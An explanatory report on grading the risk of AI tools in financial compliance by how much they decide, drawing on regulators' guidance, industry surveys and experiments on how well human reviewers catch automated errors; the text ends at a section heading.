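# Rating the risk of AI tools in compliance by how much they decide

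## What compliance teams decide and where AI tools are used

Banks, brokerage firms and investment advisers employ compliance staff to check that the firm and its employees follow the law and the firm's own policies. Much of this work is casework, in which staff check a request, an advertisement or a suspicious message against a rule and record the outcome. AI tools now do parts of this casework, from summarising a file to closing a case that no person has opened. A firm that uses such a tool has to judge how much harm it could do. One way is to assess the tool's decision authority, meaning how far its output determines the outcome of a case, whatever the tool's official role.

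### Who decides, and who answers for it

The details depend on the kind of firm. A broker-dealer buys and sells securities for customers and for itself. In the United States, its main rule-writer is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a not-for-profit body that also examines its member firms and enforces its rules, under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA's yearly oversight report gives an idea of the range of the work, with topics such as money laundering, manipulative trading, employees' outside business activities, record-keeping, advertising, and the prices customers get on their orders. Managers in the business are responsible for day-to-day supervision, and some of them must pass an examination to qualify as "principals". Compliance officers write the procedures, train staff, monitor activity and advise on hard cases, and at many firms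 they also decide some cases themselves.

An investment adviser manages money or gives advice for a fee, and has a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to put its clients' interests first. Advisers registered with the SEC must have written compliance policies, review them every year and appoint a chief compliance officer. A bank's compliance staff work apart from the business lines they check. They spend much of their effort monitoring payments for signs of money laundering and reporting suspicious ones to the authorities.

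Compliance teams are often small. ACA Group (2026), a company that sells compliance services and software, worked with the Investment Adviser Association and Yuter Compliance Consulting to survey 411 investment adviser firms in April and May 2026. At 45% of the firms, the compliance programme had two to five staff, and about 60% of chief compliance officers also held other roles, such as finance director or general counsel. Teams like these have an obvious reason to want a tool that reduces the number of cases they have to review.

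A firm is responsible for the outcome of a compliance case no matter who handles it, and using an AI tool does not change this. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires each member to have a reasonably designed supervisory system that fits its business. When misconduct comes to light, the firm must also work out its cause and extent, according to *Internal Reviews Covering the Use of AI by FINRA Associated Persons*, a lawyers' alert in National Law Review. According to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*, FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, told a Bloomberg conference that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI" and that FINRA wants to see accountable people looking at the results. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority took a similar position in October 2026, proposing no new rules and holding firms responsible for how AI-supported tools affect consumers, according to Greenberg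 Traurig's *AI In UK Financial Services* (2026).

It is less settled how much checking of the model this requires. In *GenAI*, a chapter of its December 2025 oversight report, FINRA writes that a firm relying on generative AI for supervision "may consider" the model's integrity, reliability and accuracy in its procedures. The law firm Debevoise put this more strongly in its client note, *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), as something firms "should ensure". The binding requirement is the older duty to run a reasonable supervisory system.

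### Four kinds of outcome

An approval is the simplest decision a compliance team makes. Suppose an employee of a brokerage firm wants to buy fifty shares in a supermarket chain for her own account, and the firm's policy requires her to ask first. Someone in compliance checks whether the company is on the restricted list (companies in which staff may not trade, often because the firm holds confidential information about them) and whether the firm is about to trade the same share for clients, then approves or refuses the request. Most such requests are routine, but occasionally one is an attempt to trade on inside information, and it can look the same as the others.

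An exception is permission to depart from a rule or policy in one case. Suppose a firm requires employees to hold any share for at least thirty days, and one of them asks to sell on day twelve to pay for an operation. The policy forbids the sale, so the compliance officer has to look beyond the rule and decide whether the reason is good enough, and whether the next person with a similar reason would get the same answer. A firm can grant exceptions to its own rules but not to the law.

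Compliance teams also review disclosures and client communications, including advertisements, newsletters, and the documents that tell clients about fees and conflicts of interest. If an advertisement shows a fund's returns over the past five years, for example, the reviewer checks that the figures are right, that the text gives risks as well as gains, and that nothing in it promises future profit. A mistake reaches everyone who sees the advertisement. For most material aimed at the general public, FINRA's rules require a principal's approval before first use.

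The remaining kind of outcome comes from surveillance. Software scans messages, trades and payments and raises an alert when something matches a suspicious pattern, such as a trader writing to a client, "not on here, text me". A reviewer reads the exchange and either closes the alert or escalates it to someone who can investigate. The volume is large, and communications now include chat platforms, voice calls and video meetings as well as email and Bloomberg messaging. A-Team Insight reports that surveillance systems process more data than ever but still struggle to identify real risk. Its account draws on interviews at 16 firms for a study commissioned by Saifr, which sells compliance software.

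Errors in surveillance are also less likely to be corrected than errors elsewhere. An employee who is wrongly refused can complain, and a marketing department will ask about an advertisement if its review is late. Nobody outside the surveillance team is waiting for an alert to be reviewed, so one closed by mistake tends to stay closed.

### Three kinds of tool

A classifier assigns each case a score. For messages, it typically learns from a few thousand examples that people have marked as harmless or suspicious, then gives each new message a number between 0 and 1. The firm picks a threshold, and messages that score above it become alerts while the rest pass. A lower threshold catches more misconduct but also raises more false alarms, so choosing the threshold is a policy decision.

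A language model takes in text and produces text. It can summarize forty pages of account history in a paragraph, draft a reply to an employee's request, or compare an advertisement with the firm's disclosure rules and list what seems to be missing. Its typical fault is hallucination, which FINRA describes as inaccurate or misleading information that the model presents as fact. In compliance work, the model might cite a rule that does not exist or write a summary that seems complete but leaves out the one message that mattered.

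An AI agent also takes actions. It is usually a language model with access to other software, and it repeatedly plans a step, carries it out and reads the result before planning the next. Given an alert about a trade, an agent could fetch the trader's orders, search the trader's messages from that morning, write a note on what it found and close the alert. FINRA's *Types of AI Agents* (2026) lists agents that monitor alerts for market manipulation and insider trading among the types the industry is beginning to explore.

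A tool's effect on the outcome depends on whether it prepares material, recommends an answer, filters which cases a person sees, or decides. The kind of tool does not determine which of these it does. A simple classifier can close cases, while a complex agent may only collect documents for a person to read. The kinds of tool also overlap, since a firm can use a language model as a classifier by instructing it to answer only "close" or "escalate".

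### What firms say they use

FINRA (2025) published a list of fourteen uses of generative AI among its members in July 2025, and the oversight report of 9 December carried the list again, as Covington's *FINRA highlights trends and risks in member firms use of GenAI* (2025) shows. The most common is summarisation and information extraction. The other thirteen are:

- conversational question answering
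- sentiment analysis
- translation
- drafting
- classification
- workflow automation
- coding
- database queries
- synthetic data
- personalisation and recommendation
- pattern analysis
- data transformation
- modelling and simulation

A year earlier, FINRA had named only three uses: summarising, analysing across data sets, and retrieving passages from company policies. Debevoise counts a dozen additions in the new list, though some of the increase may come from dividing uses into narrower categories.

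The list covers whole firms, not just their compliance departments, and includes no percentages. Most entries describe help with reading and writing, which fits FINRA's remark that firms have started by making internal processes and information retrieval more efficient. The entries that come closest to deciding a case are classification, which FINRA defines as sorting documents or transactions into preset categories, and workflow automation, which includes routing and agents.

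The best figures on AI use in compliance come from surveys, most of them run by companies with something to sell. The newest, ACA Group's *86% of Financial Services Firms Use AI*, reports answers collected by September 2026 from 261 ACA clients and members of the National Society of Compliance Professionals. The typical respondent worked at a firm with 11 to 50 employees. While 86% of the firms formally use AI, 43% use it for at least one compliance activity, and those firms apply it to about three tasks on average. The most common task is reviewing marketing and advertising, at 41% of the firms that use AI in compliance. That is roughly 18% of all the firms if the 43% refers to all respondents.

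Use looks lower when firms are asked about particular functions. ACA surveyed more than 200 US firms in spring 2026, and *AI Use in Financial Services Compliance and Operations Is Widespread But Shallow* (2026) reports that average use across compliance functions was under 20%. This is compatible with the 43% figure because a firm that uses AI for a single task counts fully towards the 43% but barely raises an average over many functions. Most of the use was of desktop tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot, outside the systems in which firms handle their cases. Fewer than 5% of respondents had AI built into their operations.

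AI use varies by compliance task. In the spring survey, administration of the compliance programme ranked first, followed by surveillance of electronic messages and marketing review. Monitoring of employees' trading ranked low both in current use and among the uses firms wanted. So AI has gone furthest into client communications and message surveillance, and is barely used to approve personal trades. None of these releases gives a figure for exceptions.

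Older and weaker surveys give roughly similar results. In ACA Group's *2025 AI Benchmarking Report*, which had 244 respondents, the most common uses of AI in compliance were developing policies (53%), monitoring and testing (48%), training and employee communications (46%) and employee surveillance (41%), though ACA does not make clear which firms the percentages are based on. Only a small share used AI for investigations or discipline. Global Relay, which sells message archiving and surveillance, reports in *Channel Bans Reach Four-Year High* that 43% of its respondents counted communications monitoring among the most valuable uses of AI in compliance. It gives no sample size, and it asked about value rather than use.

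Agents are at an earlier stage. Nearly one in four firms in ACA Group's September survey were experimenting with them. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026) puts the share at 52%, but that figure covers all of financial services and agents for any purpose.

None of these surveys records how much the AI tools decide, which matters for risk. A firm that reports using AI for marketing review may have a tool that flags a missing risk warning or one that approves the advertisement for publication. The figures on oversight only partly fill this gap. In the September survey, 60% of firms had people review AI outputs on an ongoing basis and another 26% did so ad hoc, but only 38% had a formal programme to test or validate the outputs. Most firms therefore rely on reviewers to catch the tools' mistakes, and fewer have measured how often the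 tools make them.

### One classifier in two settings

A risk rating here is a grade of low, medium or high that a firm gives to one use of a tool. Inherent risk is the risk of that use before taking into account controls, which are the checks and limits the firm puts around the tool. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are working. The grade belongs to the use and not to the underlying model, as an example with invented numbers shows.

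A bank's surveillance system flags 1,000 messages a day, ten of which involve real misconduct. The bank buys a classifier that scores each flagged message. It scores 700 of them below 0.2, including one of the ten that involve misconduct.

In the first setting, the classifier only highlights the phrases that raised a message's score, and a reviewer still opens all 1,000 alerts. The bad message with the low score has nothing highlighted, but the reviewer may still notice it. In the second setting, the bank lets the same classifier close every alert that scores below 0.2. The reviewer now opens 300 alerts a day and never sees the bad message, so 250 cases of misconduct go unread over 250 working days.

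The model, its training and its error rate are the same in both settings, so a risk rating based on the model would be the same for both. Rating each use separately allows a low rating for the highlighter and a high one for the closer.

Controls reduce the number of missed cases only modestly. Suppose the bank has someone re-read a random tenth of the closed alerts, and this person never errs. They will find about 25 of the 250 bad messages in a year. The inherent risk is 250 missed cases and the residual risk is about 225, unless the bank learns from the 25 and lowers its threshold.

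The advantage of the first setting depends on the reviewer. If she catches a share *c* of the bad messages that the classifier scored low, 250 × (1 − *c*) of them get past her in a year, or 50 at *c* = 0.8. A reviewer with 1,000 alerts to clear may come to look only at the highlighted phrases. In that case *c* is close to zero, and the team misses nearly as many bad messages with the highlighting tool as with the closing tool.

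## How much of a decision an AI tool makes

The bank's highlighting and closing tools used the same classifier but differed in what happened to an alert after the classifier scored it. A scale of decision authority has to capture that difference. Four levels are enough for most compliance work: a tool can prepare, recommend, filter or decide.

### The four levels

A tool that prepares organizes the material of a case without recommending an outcome. When the employee asks to buy her fifty supermarket shares, the tool puts her past trades, the restricted list and the firm's pending client orders on one page. The reviewer can open every record behind that page. An error affects the outcome if the tool leaves something out, such as a client order from that morning, and the reviewer does not look for it.

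A tool that recommends takes in the same material and adds a proposed answer, such as "approve: not restricted, no client orders". The reviewer still sees the case, and nothing happens until she accepts or rejects the proposal. A wrong recommendation becomes a wrong outcome only if she accepts it.

Filtering tools select which cases from a stream people will review. A surveillance system might take in 200,000 messages a day and raise 1,000 of them as alerts. Reviewers see only those 1,000, and no case file shows that anyone considered the rest. If the system wrongly scores a trader's message just below the threshold, no one reads it, so the error takes effect without anyone agreeing to it.

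A tool that decides settles the case itself. It approves a share purchase and releases the order, or closes an alert and logs a reason. Afterwards, a person may see the record, a weekly count, or nothing. Any error the tool makes is the firm's error as soon as it occurs. A person can only try to undo it, which may be impossible once a trade has gone through.

Filtering differs only slightly from deciding. Automatic closure ends a case or alert without a person examining it, and a message that never becomes an alert also goes unexamined. But automatic closure counts as deciding because it records an outcome in the firm's name, while a filter only leaves cases alone.

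The scale ignores how sophisticated a tool is, so a three-line script that approves every request under $1,000 counts as making decisions. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, takes a similar approach in a framework it gave its examiners in November 2026. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), examiners should look mainly at the consequences of a system's actions, how autonomous it is and how effectively people oversee it, and less at its technical sophistication. An agent that can start customer transactions may be riskier than a more advanced model that only helps with internal drafting. The OCC does not expect banks to use the framework to assess themselves.

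### Why filtering ranks above recommending

A tool that only sorts cases ranks above one that proposes answers because nobody examines the cases the sorting tool leaves out.

The arithmetic is the same as for the bank's two tools. A tool with a 2% error rate makes 20 wrong recommendations in 1,000 cases, and if a reviewer catches half of them, 10 errors get through. If the tool wrongly filters out those 20 cases instead, all 20 errors get through. For the same cases and error rate, a filter always lets through at least as many errors as a tool whose recommendations a person reviews.

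Filters also give the firm less to learn from. When a reviewer rejects a recommendation, the firm has a record that someone thought the tool was wrong, but it has no such record when a filter drops a message. The firm will not know how often the filter drops messages it should have kept until someone reads a sample of them. The opposite mistake is easier to spot, because reviewers complain when a filter wastes their time by letting through too many harmless messages.

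The ranking has limits. A filter that drops 50 cases at a 2% error rate misses one, while the recommending tool above lets ten errors through, so a tool that decides less can still let more errors through if it handles more cases. Surveillance teams can also fairly point out that nobody could read 200,000 messages a day. Without the classifier they would rely on a cruder filter, such as a list of suspicious words, which might miss more. That is a good reason to compare a new filter's misses with the old one's, but nobody reads the messages that either filter drops.

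### How other scales divide the same ground

The *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* (2026) sorts AI systems by human oversight. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the worldwide body of securities regulators, published the non-binding guide on 25 May 2026 as a starting point for supervisors to adapt. It applies to everything from older machine learning to agents, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026).

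Mondaq's *Spotlight On AI In Financial Services*, a law-firm bulletin, sets out the toolkit's four levels of human oversight. With a human in control, the system cannot act alone, and a person decides whether to use its output. With a human in the loop, the system acts only if a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a person disapproves. With a human out of the loop, it acts without human involvement. Oversight is one of three factors in judging risk, along with the nature and complexity of the system and the harm it could do to clients and markets.

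An older scale comes from research on cockpits, control rooms and other places where people work with machines. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, for example by automating the first two almost fully and leaving the choice entirely to a person.

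| Level | Closest level in the IOSCO toolkit | Stage in Parasuraman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prepares | Human in control | Acquiring and analysing information |
| Recommends | Human in control, or in the loop if approval triggers the action | Choosing an action, with the final choice left to a person |
| Filters | None: a person controls the cases shown, and is out of the loop for the rest | Acquiring information, with a high degree of automation |
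| Decides | Human on the loop or out of the loop | Choosing an action and carrying it out |

The mismatch over filtering matters most in practice. A firm whose reviewers judge every alert can truthfully say that it has a human in the loop, even though no human sees the 199,000 messages that raised no alert. Parasuraman and his co-authors come closer to addressing this problem by distinguishing highlighting, which leaves the original information visible, from filtering, which shows the operator only selected items. This is much like the difference between a tool that marks suspicious phrases and one that chooses which messages to show.

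Unlike the four levels here, the IOSCO levels distinguish between tools whose decisions a person can veto and tools whose decisions a person cannot. A veto matters only if someone uses it. If a tool approves requests after a 24-hour window for objections and nobody opens the list, the tool has decided every case even though a human is on the loop.

The labels also change meaning from one authority to another. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a June consultation draft from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, describes "human-on-the-loop" as intervention periodically or only where necessary. Its example is a chatbot that answers routine questions and alerts staff when a customer seems frustrated. Staff never see most of the conversations, so the chatbot decides which ones reach them as well as how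 to answer. Under the IOSCO definition, the same label could describe a reviewer who looks at every case and has the right to object. The label is therefore less informative than knowing what happens to a case if no person touches it.

How much a tool decides also depends on what counts as a case. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes a large bank, one of the draft's case studies, whose systems monitor more than 80 million signals a day for fraud. An AI agent proposes detection rules, and the bank's analysts approve each new rule before it goes live. The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. If each rule counts as a case, the agent only recommends. But an approved rule then acts as a filter, which the agent helped design, for a very large number of payments that no analyst will look at. The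 bank credits the system with helping to cut fraud losses by over 20% in half a year, but that figure does not show how much of the reduction came from the agent.

Agents can also move between levels within a single case. An agent handling an alert may prepare by fetching a trader's orders, filter by choosing which of his messages to put in its note, and decide by closing the alert, all within a minute. In its final guidance in October, the Financial Stability Board said firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for human approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. A trigger just before the closing step would turn that decision into a recommendation, but it would not restore the messages the agent had left out of the note.

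The Asian Banker reports that some supervisors are experimenting with a second AI system that assesses the first, which the IOSCO toolkit calls "AI as a judge". The second system may catch errors, but if no person has read the case, the two tools have still decided it.

### Formal and actual authority

What a tool decides in practice (its actual authority) can come to differ from what the procedure allows it to decide (its formal authority), even if nobody changes the procedure. This can happen because, as Parasuraman and colleagues point out, automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it.

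Often the cause is the design of a form. Suppose the approval screen opens with the tool's answer already filled in, so the reviewer can agree with one click. The procedure also allows the reviewer to disagree, but that requires a reason code and a paragraph of explanation, and may lead to a call from the manager whose request is now late.

Time pressure has a similar effect. A reviewer with 400 recommendations to clear in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. If a proper reading takes six minutes, she can properly read at most 80 files, and the tool in effect decides the other 320, although the log will show her name on all 400.

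A tool that formally only prepares material for a reviewer can become a filter when it summarizes that material. If the reviewer reads a paragraph instead of forty pages, the tool has selected which facts she knows about. The summary's wording also matters. "Client confirmed that he accepted the risks" might be a fair summary of an email that says "fine, whatever you think", but a reviewer who saw the email would probably ask another question.

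A tool that only ranks alerts can also determine which ones a person sees. This is easier to miss because the tool seems to leave nothing out. Suppose it ranks 500 new alerts a day by urgency and the team reads the top 300. The other 200 wait, and the next morning 500 more arrive, many with higher scores. If the firm closes any alert that is more than thirty days old, the low-ranked ones are closed without anyone reading them.

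A tool's actual authority can also be lower than its formal authority. Reviewers who distrust a tool may ignore its recommendations and work through each file as they did before, in which case the tool has almost no influence on their decisions.

The Financial Stability Board's June draft similarly distinguishes between meaningful and nominal oversight. Oversight is meaningful when people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". The reviewer with 72 seconds per file has the authority but lacks the ability, and the one with the pre-filled form lacks the incentive. Even with time and a neutral form, people may accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias and have studied it in experiments.

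System logs can show how often a reviewer opened the underlying file, how long she spent on it, and how far down the queue the team got. These are only clues to how much the tool decides, since a person can open a document without reading it. To find out whether the tool changed outcomes, the firm needs to know what would have happened without it.

### Two figures for one tool

Suppose a firm receives 1,000 approval requests in a month. A tool clears 600 without human review and recommends an answer on the other 400, which a reviewer then decides. In a blind re-review, the firm gives those 400 files to a second reviewer who sees neither the tool's output nor the first reviewer's outcome, which the tool may have influenced. The second reviewer reaches a different outcome in 40 cases.

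The firm can now report that the tool settled 60% of all requests without a person seeing them, and that blind re-review changed 10% of the outcomes that a person had decided with the tool's help.

The two figures measure different things and should stay separate. The 60% is the share of requests on which nobody exercised judgement, though a person would have cleared many of them too. The 10% is the share of the remaining 400 in which the outcome differed, or 4% of all requests. To compare the two groups, the firm could put a sample of the 600 through the same blind re-review. If the second reviewer would have refused one in a hundred of the sample, the tool decides all 600 alone, but mostly as a person would have decided them.

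The 10% is hard to interpret on its own, because two people who read the same file without a tool will sometimes disagree. They will rarely differ on whether a company is on the restricted list, but they may well differ on whether an operation is a good enough reason to sell shares on day twelve. The firm therefore needs a baseline, which it can get by giving similar files to two unaided reviewers and counting how often their outcomes differ.

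If the baseline is 7%, about 28 of the 400 outcomes would have changed even without the tool, which leaves a gap of 3 percentage points, or 12 cases, to explain. If the baseline is 10%, there is no gap, and the re-review gives no evidence that the tool influenced anyone.

Subtracting the baseline gives a minimum for the tool's influence. Let *d* be the share of outcomes that change in blind re-review, *b* the baseline, and *s* the share of cases in which the first reviewer would have decided differently without the tool. If both comparisons use the same mix of files and equally skilled reviewers, then apart from sampling error

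|*d* − *b*| ≤ *s* ≤ *d* + *b*.

The lower limit holds because each outcome the tool changes can create or remove at most one disagreement with the second reviewer. The upper limit holds because, whenever the tool changes the first reviewer's answer, the second reviewer must disagree with either the old answer or the new one. With *d* at 10% and *b* at 7%, the tool changed between 3% and 17% of the outcomes, or 12 to 68 cases. The range is wide because a tool can push the first reviewer towards the answer the second would have given, which hides disagreement.

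Chance adds further uncertainty. With 400 files in the re-review and another 400 in the baseline, the margin of error on the gap between them is about 4 percentage points at the usual 95% confidence level, so a gap of 3 points could be luck. Cutting the margin to 2 points would take roughly 1,500 files in each group. A small adviser with two compliance staff will not have that many, but it can still learn something by reading the 40 changed cases one by one.

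At a firm of any size, someone has to read the cases where the outcome changed and judge which outcome was correct, because blind re-review measures only the tool's influence. The tool may have spotted a restricted company that the second reviewer overlooked.

### Reading an override rate

Many firms will look first at the override rate, the share of a tool's recommendations that reviewers reject. It is easy to collect because the case system already records both the recommendation and the outcome. But a low rate can mean either that the tool is accurate or that the reviewer is not paying attention.

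Suppose reviewers reject 8 of the 400 recommendations, an override rate of 2%. Perhaps the tool was wrong 8 times and the reviewers caught every error. Or perhaps it was wrong 80 times, they caught 8, and 72 wrong outcomes went through. In general, if the tool is wrong in a share *e* of cases, reviewers catch a share *c* of the errors, and they mistakenly reject a share *f* of the correct recommendations, then

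override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

One number cannot determine three unknowns. The 2% might even consist entirely of mistakes by reviewers, who rejected 8 recommendations that were correct.

Blind re-review helps distinguish these cases. If the tool is accurate and the reviewers are careful, a second reviewer should disagree with the final outcomes at about the baseline rate, or around 28 times in 400. If inattentive reviewers have missed 72 errors, the second reviewer should disagree far more often.

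A high override rate is also ambiguous, because the tool may be poor or the reviewers may distrust a good one. For AI agents, the Financial Stability Board's draft advises firms to investigate both cases where reviewers consistently approve without changes and cases where overrides suggest the agent is pursuing the wrong goals.

Comparing reviewers is more informative than looking at the overall rejection rate. Suppose a firm assigns cases at random among five reviewers. Four of them reject about 5% of the tool's recommendations, while the fifth has rejected none in 3,000. The tool and the mix of cases are the same for all five, so the difference must come from the reviewers. The fifth reviewer may be right and the other four may reject too much, but the firm now knows to re-review the fifth reviewer's cases first.

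## Whether human review limits the tool's influence

A firm that gives a recommending tool a low rating assumes that the reviewer will catch most of its errors. In the formula for the override rate, it assumes a high *c* (the share of wrong recommendations she rejects) and a low *f* (the share of correct ones she rejects by mistake). Experiments have found both automation bias, which lowers *c*, and the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, which raises *f* because people who distrust a machine overrule it even when it is right.

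Few of these experiments involve compliance staff. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Rheault et al., 2026) reviewed research on related casework and called human oversight "the most proposed and least evaluated component". The only directly relevant evidence it found was a very small test (n = 10), where expert reviewers accepted deliberately misleading threat reports as genuine about as often as real ones.

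### Reviewing a language model's answers

The most informative recent experiment is on content review. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had 450 members of the public in Germany report illegal posts on a mock social network. Each participant viewed 12 posts, two of which broke German criminal law. For those two, they had to choose the legal provision that applied and justify the choice with evidence from the post.

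A third of the participants worked without help. Another third saw one provision highlighted, with a short rationale. The rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none highlighted. In both assisted groups, the AI's help was right for one illegal post and wrong for the other.

When the help was right, 86.7% of people who saw a single recommendation chose the correct provision, compared with 82.0% of those who saw arguments on both sides, a difference that could be due to chance. When the help was wrong, those figures fell to 46.0% and 74.0%. So more than half of the people who saw a wrong recommendation answered incorrectly, although they could choose any other provision and earned a bonus for accuracy. Some would have been wrong without help too, but the 28-point gap between the groups comes from how the interface presented the same error.

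Participants did worst when the AI suggested a provision close to the right one, such as incitement to crime instead of hate speech, and much better when the suggestion was irrelevant. In compliance, a near miss might be a recommendation based on last year's version of the right policy. Language models make this kind of mistake. In tests on Indian contract law, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) found that models' rate of confident errors peaked at 31.7% on questions where recent amendments had changed the statute.

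Whether arguments on both sides are better overall depends on how often the tool is wrong. If it is wrong in a share *e* of cases, the experiment's figures imply an accuracy of

- 0.867 × (1 − *e*) + 0.46 × *e* with a single recommendation
- 0.82 × (1 − *e*) + 0.74 × *e* with arguments for and against.

The two are equal when *e* is about 14%. With a tool that is wrong in 5% of cases, the single recommendation is about 3 points ahead. This is a rough guide, because the gap between 82.0% and 86.7% may not reflect a real difference, and people may behave differently with a tool that is rarely wrong. The comparison also counts all errors equally, whereas a compliance team might accept several needless escalations to avoid missing one crime.

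Studies in financial crime are closer to compliance work but provide less evidence on whether reviewers catch errors. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a tool that finds money mules, people who let criminals move money through their accounts, and explains each alert in writing. Over a month of live use with three full-time analysts, the share of alerts that proved worth pursuing rose from 61% to over 89%, and the analysts said the explanations made sorting alerts less tiring. But if the analysts' verdicts determine which alerts count as worth pursuing, more persuasive explanations could raise that share even if the alerts did not improve.

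*AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (Bagashvili, 2025), a master's dissertation, tested 52 anti-money-laundering staff at a Georgian bank on tasks such as tracing who owns a company. It compared time, accuracy, satisfaction and confidence with and without a language model. The study deserves little weight because it describes two randomly assigned groups but uses paired tests, which are meant for the same people measured twice. Better accuracy with the tool also wouldn't show that staff catch its mistakes, because average accuracy can improve even if they accept most of them.

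### Earlier experiments with professionals

The broadest earlier evidence is a meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation (a Hedges' *g* of 0.23).

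Combinations of a person and an AI were compared only with whichever did better alone. Some accounts overstate the result, such as Martech Zone, a marketing site, which writes that the combination produces worse outcomes "than either working alone". A team can do worse than a good tool and still do better than an unaided person. According to MIT Sloan, combinations worked best on tasks where people outperformed the AI and on tasks that involved creating content. If the same pattern holds in compliance, a reviewer would add more to a judgement about an employee's hardship than to a check against the restricted list.

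In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether a better tool makes people less careful. He hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each, solely on the applicants' mathematical ability, for which he had real test scores. He randomly assigned each recruiter either no tool or one of three tools, and told those with a tool how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were for practice, with feedback. The results cover the other 32 and exclude the 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

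| Tool | Accuracy of the tool alone | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| Weaker | about 75% | 75.4% | 30 |
| Stronger | about 85% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Perfect | 100% | 84.8% | 19 |

The figures for the three tools add Dell'Acqua's estimated effects to the average for recruiters without one.

His explanation is that people read a file only when it seems worth the effort. In a simplified version of his model, a correct outcome is worth 1 to the reviewer, and a full reading always gives the right answer, but the effort of reading subtracts *C*. If the tool is wrong with probability *e*, accepting its answer unread is worth 1 − *e*, while reading the file is worth 1 − *C*. She therefore reads only if *e* is greater than *C*. If *C* is 0.1 and the tool is wrong 15% of the time, she reads every file and makes no mistakes. If the tool's error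 rate falls to 8%, she stops reading, and 8% of the outcomes are wrong.

The time data fit this model, since recruiters spent about ten seconds more on each application with the weaker tool than with no tool. The accuracy data support it only weakly. The one-percentage-point gap between the weaker and the stronger tool could easily be due to chance, although a second measure, which accounts for recruiters' confidence, gives a borderline result.

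Recruiters with the stronger tool scored about two points higher than those with no AI, though that difference could also be due to chance. The data therefore don't support part of a popular account of the study in Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*. The passage, quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*, says that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all".

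The table also shows that recruiters with the stronger tool were about ten points less accurate than the tool itself, so they must have rejected many correct recommendations. Even those with the perfect tool, which they knew to be right more than 99% of the time, overrode it in about 15% of cases and were wrong each time. A firm that looked only at override rates might have mistaken these overrides for careful review.

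Reviewers may also fail to correct a fault they know about. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. One group had no AI advice, a second had advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a model that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the second and third groups which kind of model they had. Participants followed the discriminatory model as often as the fair one.

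This does not necessarily mean that they were inattentive. The discriminatory model was more accurate in the researchers' tests (about 91% against 85%), and participants' pay depended on how well the chosen applicants performed. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. For a compliance team, the study suggests that reviewers need to know which faults they are supposed to correct.

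### When true cases are rare

Most of these experiments gave people many errors to find. Compliance reviewers see few true cases, and research on visual search suggests that this makes them miss a larger share of them.

Wolfe and colleagues had people look for target objects in simulated baggage scans. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, searchers missed 7% of the targets when half of the bags contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

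One cause is that people who rarely find anything stop looking sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* recounts eye-tracking studies in which radiologists never looked at the area around more than a third of the cancers they missed. People also become more reluctant to report a target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* notes that when threats are rare, searchers find fewer threats and raise fewer false alarms. A surveillance manager who sees false alarms falling may therefore think the team is improving when it is only flagging fewer cases.

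The bank whose classifier highlights suspicious phrases has ten cases of misconduct in 1,000 alerts, the same 1% rate as in the experiment. Among alerts with low scores, the rate is only one in 700. If the reviewer missed 30% of the 250 bad messages that get low scores each year, she would miss 75, compared with about 18 if she missed 7%. Nobody has shown that the miss rates for baggage scans apply to messages, but the calculation shows how much the number of missed messages could vary with them.

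A good tool creates a similar problem because its errors are rare. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026) tested language models on alerts raised when a customer's name resembles one on a sanctions list. It concluded that people should review the alerts a model clears, rather than the ones it escalates, because a wrongly cleared alert lets a sanctioned person through. The models let through about 2% of the listed persons whom a fixed rule had escalated. Reviewers should therefore check the cleared alerts, but they will find very few errors there. If 9,000 cleared alerts contain two real matches, a reviewer has to read 4,500 files on average for each one.

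A more accurate tool can still be the better choice even if reviewers miss a larger share of its errors. If a tool makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases and the reviewer misses 30% of them, 30 get through. If another tool makes ten errors in the same number of cases and the reviewer misses 60%, six get through. But the second tool's safety depends more on the tool itself and less on the reviewer.

### Green's objection and the reply

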